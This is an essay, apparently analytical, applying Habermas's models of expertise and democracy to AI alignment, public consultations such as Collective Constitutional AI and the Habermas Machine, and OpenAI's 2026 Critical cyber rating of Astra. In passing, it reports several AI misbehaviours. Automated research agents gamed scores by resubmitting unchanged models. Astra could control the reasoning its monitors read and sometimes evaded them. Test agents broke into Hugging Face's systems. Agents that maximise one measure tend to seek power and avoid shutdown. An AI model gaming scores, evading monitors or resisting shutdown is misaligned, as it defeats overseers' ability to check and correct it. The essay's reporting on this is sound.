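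Their proposal also changes whose views count and by how much. If developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories on request, most may say yes. Adding up the answers ignores the people who wrote the stories, who have far more at stake. Tan and colleagues suggest that such people might hold a veto. For judgements about harm, developers could likewise give more weight to the groups most likely to suffer it, who often know more about it.

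Negotiation differs from discussion, though, because two sides can reach a bargain by trading concessions while neither thinks the other has a point. The side that can more easily walk away also usually gets more. Tan and colleagues recognise this and lean towards a stricter test, which requires a standard to be justifiable to everyone on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. But where people don't actually agree, they would let developers use standards that people would hypothetically agree to. This resembles Yudkowsky's proposal, though it is more modest, and it has the same weakness. Tan and colleagues conclude that people who want collectively endorsed standards "had better make sure that a 'we' exists to endorse them".

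Gabriel also gives up the search for the true morality, because people would still reasonably disagree even if someone found it, and building it into powerful machines would mean imposing it. He looks for fair ways to choose principles and considers three. People might build on what they already share, such as human rights. They might ask what they would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Or they might vote and deliberate. Habermas objected to Rawls in 1995 that a philosopher can perform the veil experiment alone, and so settle for other people what they should work out together. Given that objection, the deliberative version of Gabriel's third option is closest to Habermas's own view.

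Much of the field has been slow to take up this question. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes alignment papers for often leaving "values" undefined and referring to human values in general, which obscures whose values they mean and for which situations. This criticism fits the research literature better than it fits the AI companies' constitutions, which define values at great length. The constitutions are open to the opposite criticism, that a few employees have written one detailed answer for everyone.

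### Ten failures and who chose them

The division between choosing goals and finding means has sharpened now that AI does some alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that try to repair the behaviour of smaller models. Each agent reads the literature, proposes a training method, trains a model for about half an hour and receives a score. Five agents work on a problem in parallel for up to 48 hours and can see one another's results.

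The agents worked on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth) and jailbreaks (users tricking a model into helping with something harmful). Three to five public tests measured each failure. A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. These scores were averaged so that a method that failed to improve on even one test scored zero overall. A separate check rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

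The agents reduced all ten failures and, according to Anthropic, closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. For deception, they averaged 85 per cent across several runs, while proposals by six human safety researchers averaged 20 per cent. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The comparison with people favours the agents, because the 28 researchers who took part had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

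Starting the agents off with a human idea made no measurable difference. If this holds up, people may soon have little to add to the search for means, but they would still set the goals. Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures because these were widely studied and plausible in a deployed model. They describe a division of labour in which a human chooses or builds the tests and the agents look for promising methods, which is Weber's model with the agents as officials.

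The arrangement seems harmless for some of the failures, since hardly anyone defends deception. Other definitions plainly contain a practical question. A model violates privacy when it reveals or acts on personal information "where it should not". Suppose a teenager tells a school's chatbot that she is pregnant, and her father later asks what she has been discussing. Families, teachers and doctors disagree about what the chatbot should tell him, but the designers of a privacy test have to mark one reply as correct. Social bias means letting a person's demographic group drive what the model writes, but a recipe for a Hindu wedding should probably take the guests' religion into account.

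Anthropic asks in its summary whether the study measured the right things, and mentions political bias as something the study left out. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already reported an agent that reduced political bias with minimal human intervention. Before an agent can do this, somebody has to define neutrality. A neutral model might present both sides on the top rate of income tax, but presenting both sides on whether vaccines cause autism would mislead people. Citizens disagree about whether many questions between these two cases are still open to debate, and searching for better training methods will not settle which ones are.

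How hard a question is to measure does not determine whether it is technical or practical. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that alignment research includes "fuzzy" tasks whose results are hard to check, so people and agents may both miss a systematic error and become confident in an unsafe system. One such hard-to-check question is whether a model conceals its aims, which has a factual answer and should not be settled by a vote. Whether a chatbot should talk a user out of leaving his job is a practical question, even though a test could score the replies in seconds. Public debate is most at risk when a practical question is easy to score, because people can mistake the score for an answer.

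The agents sometimes treated the score as the goal. The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent), usually because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method.

Companies' interests can also influence which failures alignment work addresses. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* cites the complaint that alignment work often turns into product development in disguise. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, go further and argue that people must first align the economy with human wellbeing, because AI built for endless growth will pursue growth. Not all alignment depends on this, since engineers can make a chatbot more truthful without first reforming the economy. But a firm has more reason to fix faults that drive customers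 away than faults that customers enjoy, which may include flattery.

### Control before choice

Alignment researchers have a good reply to the charge of technocracy. A citizens' assembly might debate the care-home question and decide that chatbots should explain both options. That decision has no effect if engineers cannot make a model do this reliably, or if the model does it only while someone is testing it. On this view, keeping a system controllable is a technical task that any public decision about it depends on.

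The reply is stronger if the system is powerful. Tan and colleagues cite results showing that agents that maximise a single measure of value would seek power and avoid being shut down, for a wide range of such measures. People who found they had chosen the wrong goal might then be unable to change it. Tan and colleagues doubt that advanced AI has to take this form, and would rather build systems that work within a limited task, as tools do. But that is also a technical proposal for keeping people able to choose.

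Gabriel reaches a similar conclusion from political theory. He thinks people behind the veil of ignorance would probably insist on safe AI and might also want opportunities for human control, because they would know they had lives of their own to lead. Habermas did not object to technical control of things either. Whether a model follows its instructions is a question for engineers, and research on it does not take anything away from citizens.

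The term "human control" does not specify which humans are in control. A model that obeys its developer perfectly is under human control, but citizens who want it to behave differently can only ask the developer. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reports a harsher criticism by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who argue that describing AI as a danger to be controlled helps the companies that build it evade accountability. The danger may be real even if describing it this way has that effect.

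Engineers also cannot finish the work on control before questions about values come up. They have to decide whose instruction a model follows when the company and the user disagree, what it should refuse to do even for its owner, and who may retrain it. OpenAI's ranking of instructions is one answer to the first question, and the company had to adopt some ranking before it could train a model to follow it. Building a reliable off switch is a technical task, but engineers also need to know who is allowed to use it.

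## Can consultation and AI mediation give citizens a say?

AI companies could let the public answer some of these questions, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each tried this on a small scale. Google DeepMind has built a system, named after Habermas, that mediates between people who disagree. All three projects ask ordinary people what they think, but so does an opinion poll, and Habermas did not think that counting opinions was enough.

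### Four tests

Habermas's pragmatistic model implies at least four tests for public consultations, though he never listed them. The example of the valley that had to choose a dam shows why each one matters.

- **Agenda:** Who decides what people discuss? The region found a better plan because a teacher could ask exactly when the electricity would run short.
- **Reasons:** Do people answer one another, or only vote? Most villagers changed their priorities after the farmers explained what losing the best meadows would do.
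- **Options:** Can the technical options change in response? Nobody had drawn the low dam until people reworded the goal.
- **Binding force:** Does anybody have to act on the result? The regional assembly voted, and the engineers had to build what it chose.

A consultation can do well on one test and badly on another. A referendum may bind a government even though voters had no say in how the question was worded. Students in a seminar can exchange reasons at length without obliging anyone to act.

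### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public participation in technology, asked Americans to propose principles for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe recruiting a sample of 1,002 adults that matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never heard of generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had data problems.

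Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The team first provided 21 example statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team's moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

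The team did not simply keep the most popular ones. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and each statement received a score:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose group A has twice as many members as group B. If all of A and 60 per cent of B agree with a statement, its overall support is about 87 per cent and its score is 0.60. If 86 per cent of each group agrees with another statement, its overall support is slightly lower, but its score is 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would have entered the constitution.

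*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The formula protects a minority large enough to form one of the two groups but does little for a smaller one. If wheelchair users made up one in a hundred members of each group, a statement they all rejected could still score 0.98.

The team chose the cut-off for a technical reason. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the same number from the public so that the usual training method would be likely to work. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this choice had no "true" reference point.

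Staff then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own, and kept everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

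The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and performed about as well as the other model in mathematics and general knowledge. When researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the evidence shows otherwise, while the other model declined to answer. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this for models trained this way. A participant whose principle entered the constitution therefore could not find out whether it had affected the model.

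The moderators removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because a constitution cannot give a model the ability to report anything. This was correct as a point about training. But in the pragmatistic model, an engineer would explain what such a system would require, and participants would then discuss whether they wanted a chatbot that could report its users to the police. Removing the statement prevented both the explanation and the discussion.

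Participants also voted on each principle separately, so the constitution contains no guidance on which should take priority when two conflict. For example, a user who asks for a quick answer about a drug may want it to be both simple and complete. Huang and colleagues left these trade-offs to the model and concluded that such decisions need much more human input.

The exercise had a small effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to their constitution.

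### OpenAI and the Model Spec

In February 2025 OpenAI mentioned pilot studies in which around 1,000 people had reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported on a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third in the United States. All could read English, though they could write their comments in their own language.

Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot. For each request, they ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking and wrote their own criteria for a good answer. OpenAI had selected requests on which people might reasonably disagree. It did not ask participants to read the Model Spec.

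To compare participants' views with the Model Spec, OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers by the document's rules. The model agreed with participants about 80 per cent of the time. This figure is hard to interpret because the model's earlier training on human preference data may partly explain the agreement. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced how the model read the rules. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

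OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and tested whether that wording brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the participants' answers and drafted changes. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a chatbot to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed. But no researcher could read a million people's comments this way.

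OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. Some proposals clarified wording, and others changed a principle. OpenAI said that public input was less likely to change the highest-ranking rules in the Model Spec. OpenAI's later *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

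| Test | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's study |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Participants proposed principles after seeing the team's examples | OpenAI chose the requests and the answers |
| Reasons | Participants voted on one another's statements but could not reply | Participants explained their rankings to OpenAI, not to one another |
| Options | Moderators removed wishes that a constitution could not fulfil | Participants wrote their own criteria but ranked a fixed set of answers |
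| Binding force | Anthropic chose what to use | OpenAI's reviewers chose what to use |

OpenAI's reviewers also considered dangers that the participants had no chance to consider, such as whether a permissive rule would help someone manipulate people on a mass scale. This concern was sensible and might have changed some participants' minds, but OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to them. It lists this as a limitation of the study and also doubts that a process with so many automated steps gives the result enough legitimacy.

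Both companies had some reason not to promise to obey a thousand volunteers. Nobody authorised the volunteers to make rules for hundreds of millions of users, and they will not have to answer for the consequences. Such a promise would have replaced one small unelected group with another. The lack of conversation is harder to defend, because the companies could have arranged conversation without giving up any control.

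### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, a paper in the journal *Science*, tested whether AI could help with the exchange itself. Their system, the Habermas Machine, worked with groups of about five British adults on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A round took about fifteen minutes:

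1. Each person privately writes a short paragraph with an opinion and usually some reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts 16 statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A smaller model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system treats these predictions as votes to select a winner. It repeats these steps to produce several statements.
4. The members rank the statements themselves and privately criticise the one that comes first.
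5. The system writes new statements in light of the criticisms, and the members rank those too.

The smaller model is a reward model that makes a separate prediction for each person. The voting rule also prevents nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote.

The study had 5,734 participants. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers recruited 439 people in 75 groups and made one member of each group the mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. This is a modest lead over amateurs, who had no chance to revise their statements after hearing criticism. Outside raters judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings of how fairly the two summarised people's opinions did not differ significantly.

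The criticisms led to revised statements that gave minority views more weight. Tessler and colleagues used a language model to estimate how far each statement leaned towards either side. The first statements gave minority views a weight of 0.29, matching the minority's average share of a divided group (29 per cent), and the revised statements gave them 0.36. In the three main sets of groups, members also preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. In a separate experiment, groups ranked revisions based on their criticisms above revisions that ignored them, so people were not just favouring the latest version.

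The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the minority's share of a group from the majority's. A four-to-one split scores 60 points, and a three-to-two split scores 20. Groups scored about eight points higher on average after using the machine. In a group of five, one person joining the majority raises the score by 40 points, so an eight-point rise is equivalent to one person switching in every fifth discussion.

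Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without mediation, and their groups moved no closer together. Tessler and colleagues describe this as a direct exchange of views, but these people did not talk to one another either. The result shows that the mediated process brought people closer than reading a set of opinions did, but not that it works better than a conversation.

In April and May 2023 the researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the British population on several characteristics. Every group discussed the same nine questions over three weekly one-hour sessions. The groups again became less divided, with some evidence that opinion moved in a consistent direction on five questions. Views on Brexit did not change, but support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum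 seekers to enter rose from 39 to 51 per cent.

A citizens' assembly normally hears from experts, but this one did not. Someone who wanted fewer people in prison could not ask a criminologist what happens to people after short sentences, and no official had to work out what another policy would cost. The machine mediates between citizens, but the pragmatistic model also requires an exchange between citizens and experts, like the one that produced the low dam.

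Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not check facts or keep people on topic, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. They also note that participants lose the gestures and personal relationships that come with meeting in person. They recommend using the system only within a larger process that selects a balanced range of participants.

### Agreement as a target

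Tessler and colleagues named their system the Habermas Machine because, they say, Habermas proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under idealised conditions. Critics reply that they misunderstood him. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises a 2025 argument by Volpe that Habermas saw consensus as something people presuppose when they argue, not a result a process should aim for.

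For example, two neighbours might argue about a tall hedge. Each gives reasons, which makes sense only if she thinks a good enough reason could convince the other. They may still disagree at the end, but the argument will have been useful if one has learned that the other needs light for her vegetables. A mediator who succeeds only when people agree might propose that "the hedge should respect the needs of both households", which both neighbours could sign without anyone cutting the hedge.

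Habermas's early work gives some support to the other interpretation, since in the early 1970s he explained truth as what people would agree on under ideal conditions. But Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation* (2025), cites a 2022 article in which Habermas called consensus "unattainable" and held that any outcome of a debate may be wrong and must stay open to challenge.

Tessler and colleagues answer part of this criticism well by noting that people may endorse a statement because it fairly describes a disagreement that remains. A parliament would find it useful to read, for example, that most of the group supports voting at 16, while two members fear pressure on pupils at school. But if people endorse statements for that reason too, high endorsement no longer shows that they have found common ground.

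Palomo Hernández also examines the values in the design. The researchers wrote 175 sample questions, used a language model to generate thousands more from them, and removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. He contrasts the samples, which asked about horoscopes and corporate taxes, with questions about regulating large technology companies. Leaving those out is a notable omission in a project owned by one of those companies. He accepts, however, that groups could bring their own questions to the machine, so the objection applies to the experiment rather than the system.

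His more fundamental complaint is about the participants' role. They write twice and rank statements twice, always alone, and the machine does everything in between. They never have to make themselves understood to someone who disagrees, which Habermas regarded as the difficult part of public debate. A participant's reasons reach the others only if the machine includes them in a statement, and nobody can ask her what she meant.

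Other parts of his case are weaker. He calls the machine's standard of fairness utilitarian because an earlier version, from 2022, added up the predicted agreement of all members, but the later version counts rankings. He also says the machine cannot finish without an agreement. Yet participants reported no change in their view in 60 per cent of cases, so the procedure can finish while people still disagree.

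In a further article from 2025, which Zaghouani also summarises, Oleart and Palomo Hernández call such tools a form of depoliticization. They object to treating political conflict as a problem that technology can solve, and to bypassing the organisations between citizens and the state. In a dispute about the minimum wage, for example, a cleaner can submit a paragraph to the tool, while her union can hire an economist, call a strike and raise the demand again the next year. If a ministry consulted the tool instead of the union, she might be heard more politely but lose most of her influence.

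This objection comes closest to Habermas's own account of technocratic consciousness, but its strength depends on what the tool replaces. A ministry that used the tool alongside negotiations with the union could also hear from cleaners who do not belong to a union.

Zaghouani proposes letting participants trace each clause of a statement to the comments behind it. The system could test the link by rewriting the clause without a particular comment to see what changes. Participants could also challenge clauses that misrepresent them. Each statement would have to name the conflicts that remain, and it would not count as the group's view until people had ratified it. With these changes, someone whose objection had disappeared could demand to know why. The changes are still only proposals, but researchers could test them.

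### Scale and binding force

Supporters of AI mediation reply that without it, there is seldom a good conversation among everyone affected. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay about the Habermas Machine, starts from the political scientist James Fishkin's argument that a process can hardly combine an equal voice for everyone, a large number of participants and careful thought.

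The essay's example is the American system for allocating donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, critics asked whether its rules treated older patients and different demographic groups fairly. Patients, doctors and members of the public debated the trade-offs over many rounds of consultation, and the resulting formula, which weighs ten factors, won wide praise. The process took twenty years, but it comes close to passing all four tests because people affected by a technical system contested its goals, the formula changed, and hospitals then had to use it.

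AI mediation might shorten this, and it offers an answer to Luhmann's argument that thousands of people cannot all take part. The essay suggests dividing 1,000 people into virtual tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the statements of ten tables at a time. For 10,000 residents, this would take four levels, or about an hour if each level took as long as a round in the experiment. Residents could read the statements at every level and trace their own view through them.

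Nobody knows yet whether this works, since Tessler and colleagues tested only small groups. The essay itself warns that a system seeking wide endorsement might produce short, bland statements, and that its predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. When tables are combined in stages, a view held by one resident in ten, or 1,000 people, could also drop out at the first level because it is in the minority at every table.

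AI mediators can also let people talk to each other directly instead of keeping them apart. The essay cites a 2023 study of a Stanford University online platform where an automated moderator ran group discussions. Participants rated these as highly as discussions with human moderators on several measures, such as whether the group had considered opposing arguments. This use fits Habermas's model better because the software organises the exchange while people still answer one another.

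Practical experience with the Habermas Machine is limited. Palomo Hernández wrote in 2025 that Google had not released it to the public and that only the design team had used it, in its own experiments.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that even if such a system worked well, its results should not bind anyone. They think there is no pre-existing collective will to measure, and that every summary of public opinion depends on choices about how to ask and how to combine the answers. They would use an AI-written statement to help people find a direction, and they warn against using it to make decisions or justify them afterwards.

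This warning is sound, but people whose advice never obliges anyone to act have only a chance to be heard. Habermas's later work on law offers a middle way, in which the public forms opinions and parliament makes the binding decision. A parliament could commit to debating a citizens' statement and answering it within three months. Before a consultation begins, an AI company could similarly promise to respond to every proposal with reasons and let participants reply. OpenAI did part of this when it published an account of proposals it had not adopted.

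### A mediator that can persuade

Such promises would be worth less if the system had persuaded people to hold the opinions in the first place. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The experiments did not involve mediation, but a mediator with these skills could change a whole group's opinions without anyone noticing.

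*Nobel prize winning AI technology creates the “Habermas machine”* (2024) quotes Tessler as saying that his team's model "was not trained to be persuasive but to act as a mediator". The design partly supports this, because the system predicts what people will endorse from opinions they have already written. But the researchers trained it on rankings that people gave after reading the statements. If a statement had changed somebody's mind, that person would have ranked it higher, and the model could have learned from that.

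Tessler and colleagues looked for signs of undue influence. Groups that saw more statements leaning towards the majority did not move further towards it, and in the citizens' assembly they found no significant link between the statements' leanings and the groups' changes of opinion. They concluded that the statements' content, not exposure to one side, moved groups towards the majority. This makes simple repetition an unlikely explanation but does not rule out persuasion, which also works through content.

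The assembly's most hopeful result is therefore ambiguous. Separate groups moved in the same direction on prisons and asylum, which could mean that people were persuaded by the better reasons, but could also reflect a political leaning in the one system that wrote for all of them. In an ordinary assembly each table has its own facilitator, and the facilitators' leanings may partly cancel out, whereas any leaning in the system would affect every table alike. The system was built on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, and a more capable model might write much more persuasive statements without anyone intending it.

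Organisers could investigate this by giving the same question to mediators built on models from different companies. If the groups still moved in the same direction, the mediator would be a less likely cause, although models trained on similar text may share leanings. Organisers could also return after a month and ask participants to defend their new opinion to someone who holds the old one, since people who changed their minds for a reason should be able to explain it.

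## Who should decide how far and how fast AI is developed?

In their consultations, Anthropic and OpenAI asked participants how a chatbot should answer, but not whether the companies should build more powerful models, or how soon. Those questions became harder to avoid in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over the following months, company heads, employees, the US president and the European Commission all had some part in answering them.

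### How OpenAI rated Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets rules for models with dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cyber, and AI research that improves AI itself. In each area, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the "Critical" threshold if it creates an unprecedented kind of danger.

In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks. Security researchers call an unknown flaw a "zero-day" because the software's makers have had no days to fix it. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

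On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. Its staff kept testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so the staff made a new test from 20 more recent ones in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days, or previously unknown flaws. Experts then tried it on a specially protected browser and operating system. It built an attack that ran commands on the computer once the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

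OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra, but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

The people who make such a decision all work for OpenAI or sit on its board. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The top leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. Any employee can report a breach of the rules and ask for a summary of the results. The Advisory Group may consult outside experts, and OpenAI promises outside testing if it thinks a release needs it and testers are available. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's cyber abilities first.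 The framework gives none of these outsiders a veto and has no procedure for public objections.

The framework also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" once a model becomes Critical, until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In practice, OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, then continued on a smaller scale under stricter controls. It held back a large training run for future versions until 28 August.

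OpenAI could reply that it had built the safeguards by the time it was sure of the rating. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because *Path to Astra* lists the safeguards but not the standard they had to meet. OpenAI had also promised to update the framework before any model got this far. On 18 August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the rewriting was under way, so OpenAI was revising its rules during the same weeks it was applying them.

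### Measurements and judgements

Some of the questions behind the rating are technical, others are practical in Habermas's sense, and a few require both kinds of reasoning.

| Question | Kind | Who answered it for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model turn unknown flaws into working attacks? | Technical | OpenAI's staff and expert testers |
| How often do the safeguards stop a harmful request? | Technical | OpenAI's staff and outside testers |
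| Which harms count, and how large must they be? | Practical | OpenAI |
| How much evidence is enough to act on? | Mixed | OpenAI |
| How much remaining risk is acceptable, and for what benefit? | Practical | OpenAI's leadership |
| Who may use the strongest version? | Mixed | OpenAI |

OpenAI's framework counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that closed a region's hospitals for a month and led to 400 patient deaths would probably not qualify. OpenAI explains that it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get the most attention, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. This reason is sensible, but patients in those hospitals might have chosen a different threshold.

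The definition also shapes which dangers OpenAI tracks. A tracked risk has to be measurable and new, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to repair. In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list because it did not fit these criteria. The technology writer Zvi Mowshowitz found this reasoning unconvincing. He recalls in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the earlier version had a Critical threshold for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. OpenAI still bans the use of its products for political manipulation. But a slow decline in citizens' ability to form their own opinions would be hard to fit into the new criteria, and Habermas would have considered it among the gravest harms.

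In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of jailbreaks that sought forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About 85 of every 1,000 such attempts would therefore get past Astra. Separate software then checks for misuse. If it caught nine in ten of the remaining attempts, eight or nine would succeed. Engineers can work to reduce that number, and they can say how far to trust it. Whether it is small enough depends on what one successful attack could do, who would suffer from it and what everyone else gains from the model.

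The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves open how much risk is acceptable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, similarly called it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse at the High level.

Deciding how much evidence is enough involves values as well as scientific judgment. In *Public deliberation and the fact of expertise*, the Oslo social scientists Holst and Molander use the example of a toxin. Once people have decided which of its effects are bad, scientists can measure them. But how many studies scientists need before they call the toxin harmful depends on how serious a mistake would be. OpenAI faced this question in August, when it suspected that Astra was Critical. It tightened its controls at once and paused any work on Astra that did not meet them. That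 was the cautious choice, and another company with the same test results could have waited for proof.

Releasing Astra involved a trade-off that no test could settle. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor. The overview also reports that Astra was better at controlling the written reasoning that the monitors read, and could sometimes evade them when testers told it to. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both findings, but it decided alone that the better behaviour outweighed the greater difficulty of monitoring.

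Who gets access also matters in practice, because attackers and defenders can use the same skill. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a second model rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports the company's claim that the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and produced working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use. Everyone who uses this software benefits when its makers fix the flaws. But a small hospital may take months to install the fixes, and nobody asked its staff how long they would need.

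### Who claimed the decision in 2026

OpenAI's procedure is closest to the decisionistic model, since experts report the facts and leaders choose. But Weber's politician had to answer to voters, while OpenAI's leaders answer to a board, investors and customers. The company also chose the threshold and the consequences of crossing it, and can revise both. Yet the threshold makes the choice look technocratic, because the consequences seem to follow from the test result.

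In July, some employees of AI companies who did not want to leave the question of speed to their employers raised it in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Habermas had noticed something similar in the physicists who built the atomic bomb and then argued publicly about its use. Specialists who speak up supply one side of the exchange that his pragmatistic model requires. Citizens must also be able to reply, and somebody with power must be obliged to listen.

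Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up the theme on 12 September in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, coordinate the pace of development, and support cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. Evaluators would improve the decisionistic model by giving leaders, and perhaps the public, facts that do not come from the company's own staff, but they would not change who decides. Coordination on pace would matter more. If a few firms agreed on a speed among themselves, they might well make everyone safer, but citizens would have no more say over that speed than they had when each firm set its own.

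Donald Trump gave the plainest decisionistic answer that same month, when he said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Voters would know who was responsible, but they can replace a president only every four years, and OpenAI released Astra 27 days after suspecting it was Critical. Trump also asks people to trust a president's judgement without saying what that judgement is, so people who want faster development and people who want a pause could both vote for a strong and smart president.

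On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The accord partly resembles Habermas's pragmatistic model, because politicians negotiated with the people who command the expertise, but the public had no part in it.

Voluntary promises are also weak because a company can choose which of them it wants people to judge it by. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when OpenAI named its first outside assessors in November, it said they supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, noticed that the company did not mention Altman's much stronger pledge.

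The European Commission has firmer powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can warn the Commission about a dangerous model. An elected parliament and the member governments passed the law, and courts can review how the Commission uses it. Of the 2026 cases, this comes closest to the arrangement Habermas described in *Between Facts and Norms*.

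But the law does not fix how much risk is acceptable. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lets each of them define its own criteria for acceptable risk. This leaves part of the practical question to the company, though it must now justify its criteria to the Commission, a public authority.

Another objection, made by Fourie (2025) in *Deciding How to Respond*, is that the Act has no mechanism for assessing AI's social benefits alongside its risks. The Commission's preparatory study listed six problems for the law to solve, and only one concerned missed benefits, mainly to Europe's competitiveness. Fourie wants officials to treat policymaking as structured argument about what people want AI to make possible. If a law covers only risks, officials will weigh risks against benefits informally, because they have no place to ask openly which benefits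 would justify the risks.

*The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) accuses the governance of language models of "technocratic reductionism" and calls for affected groups to have a veto over high-risk uses. But its remedy looks a lot like what it attacks. It defines governance as an optimisation problem with democratic integrity as the goal, combines people's views into a severity score, and describes governance as a "cybernetic homeostatic system". Habermas called a society that steers itself this way a negative utopia. The veto is the better half of the proposal, because people can use it for reasons that nobody thought to include in the score.

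### The case for leaving it to experts

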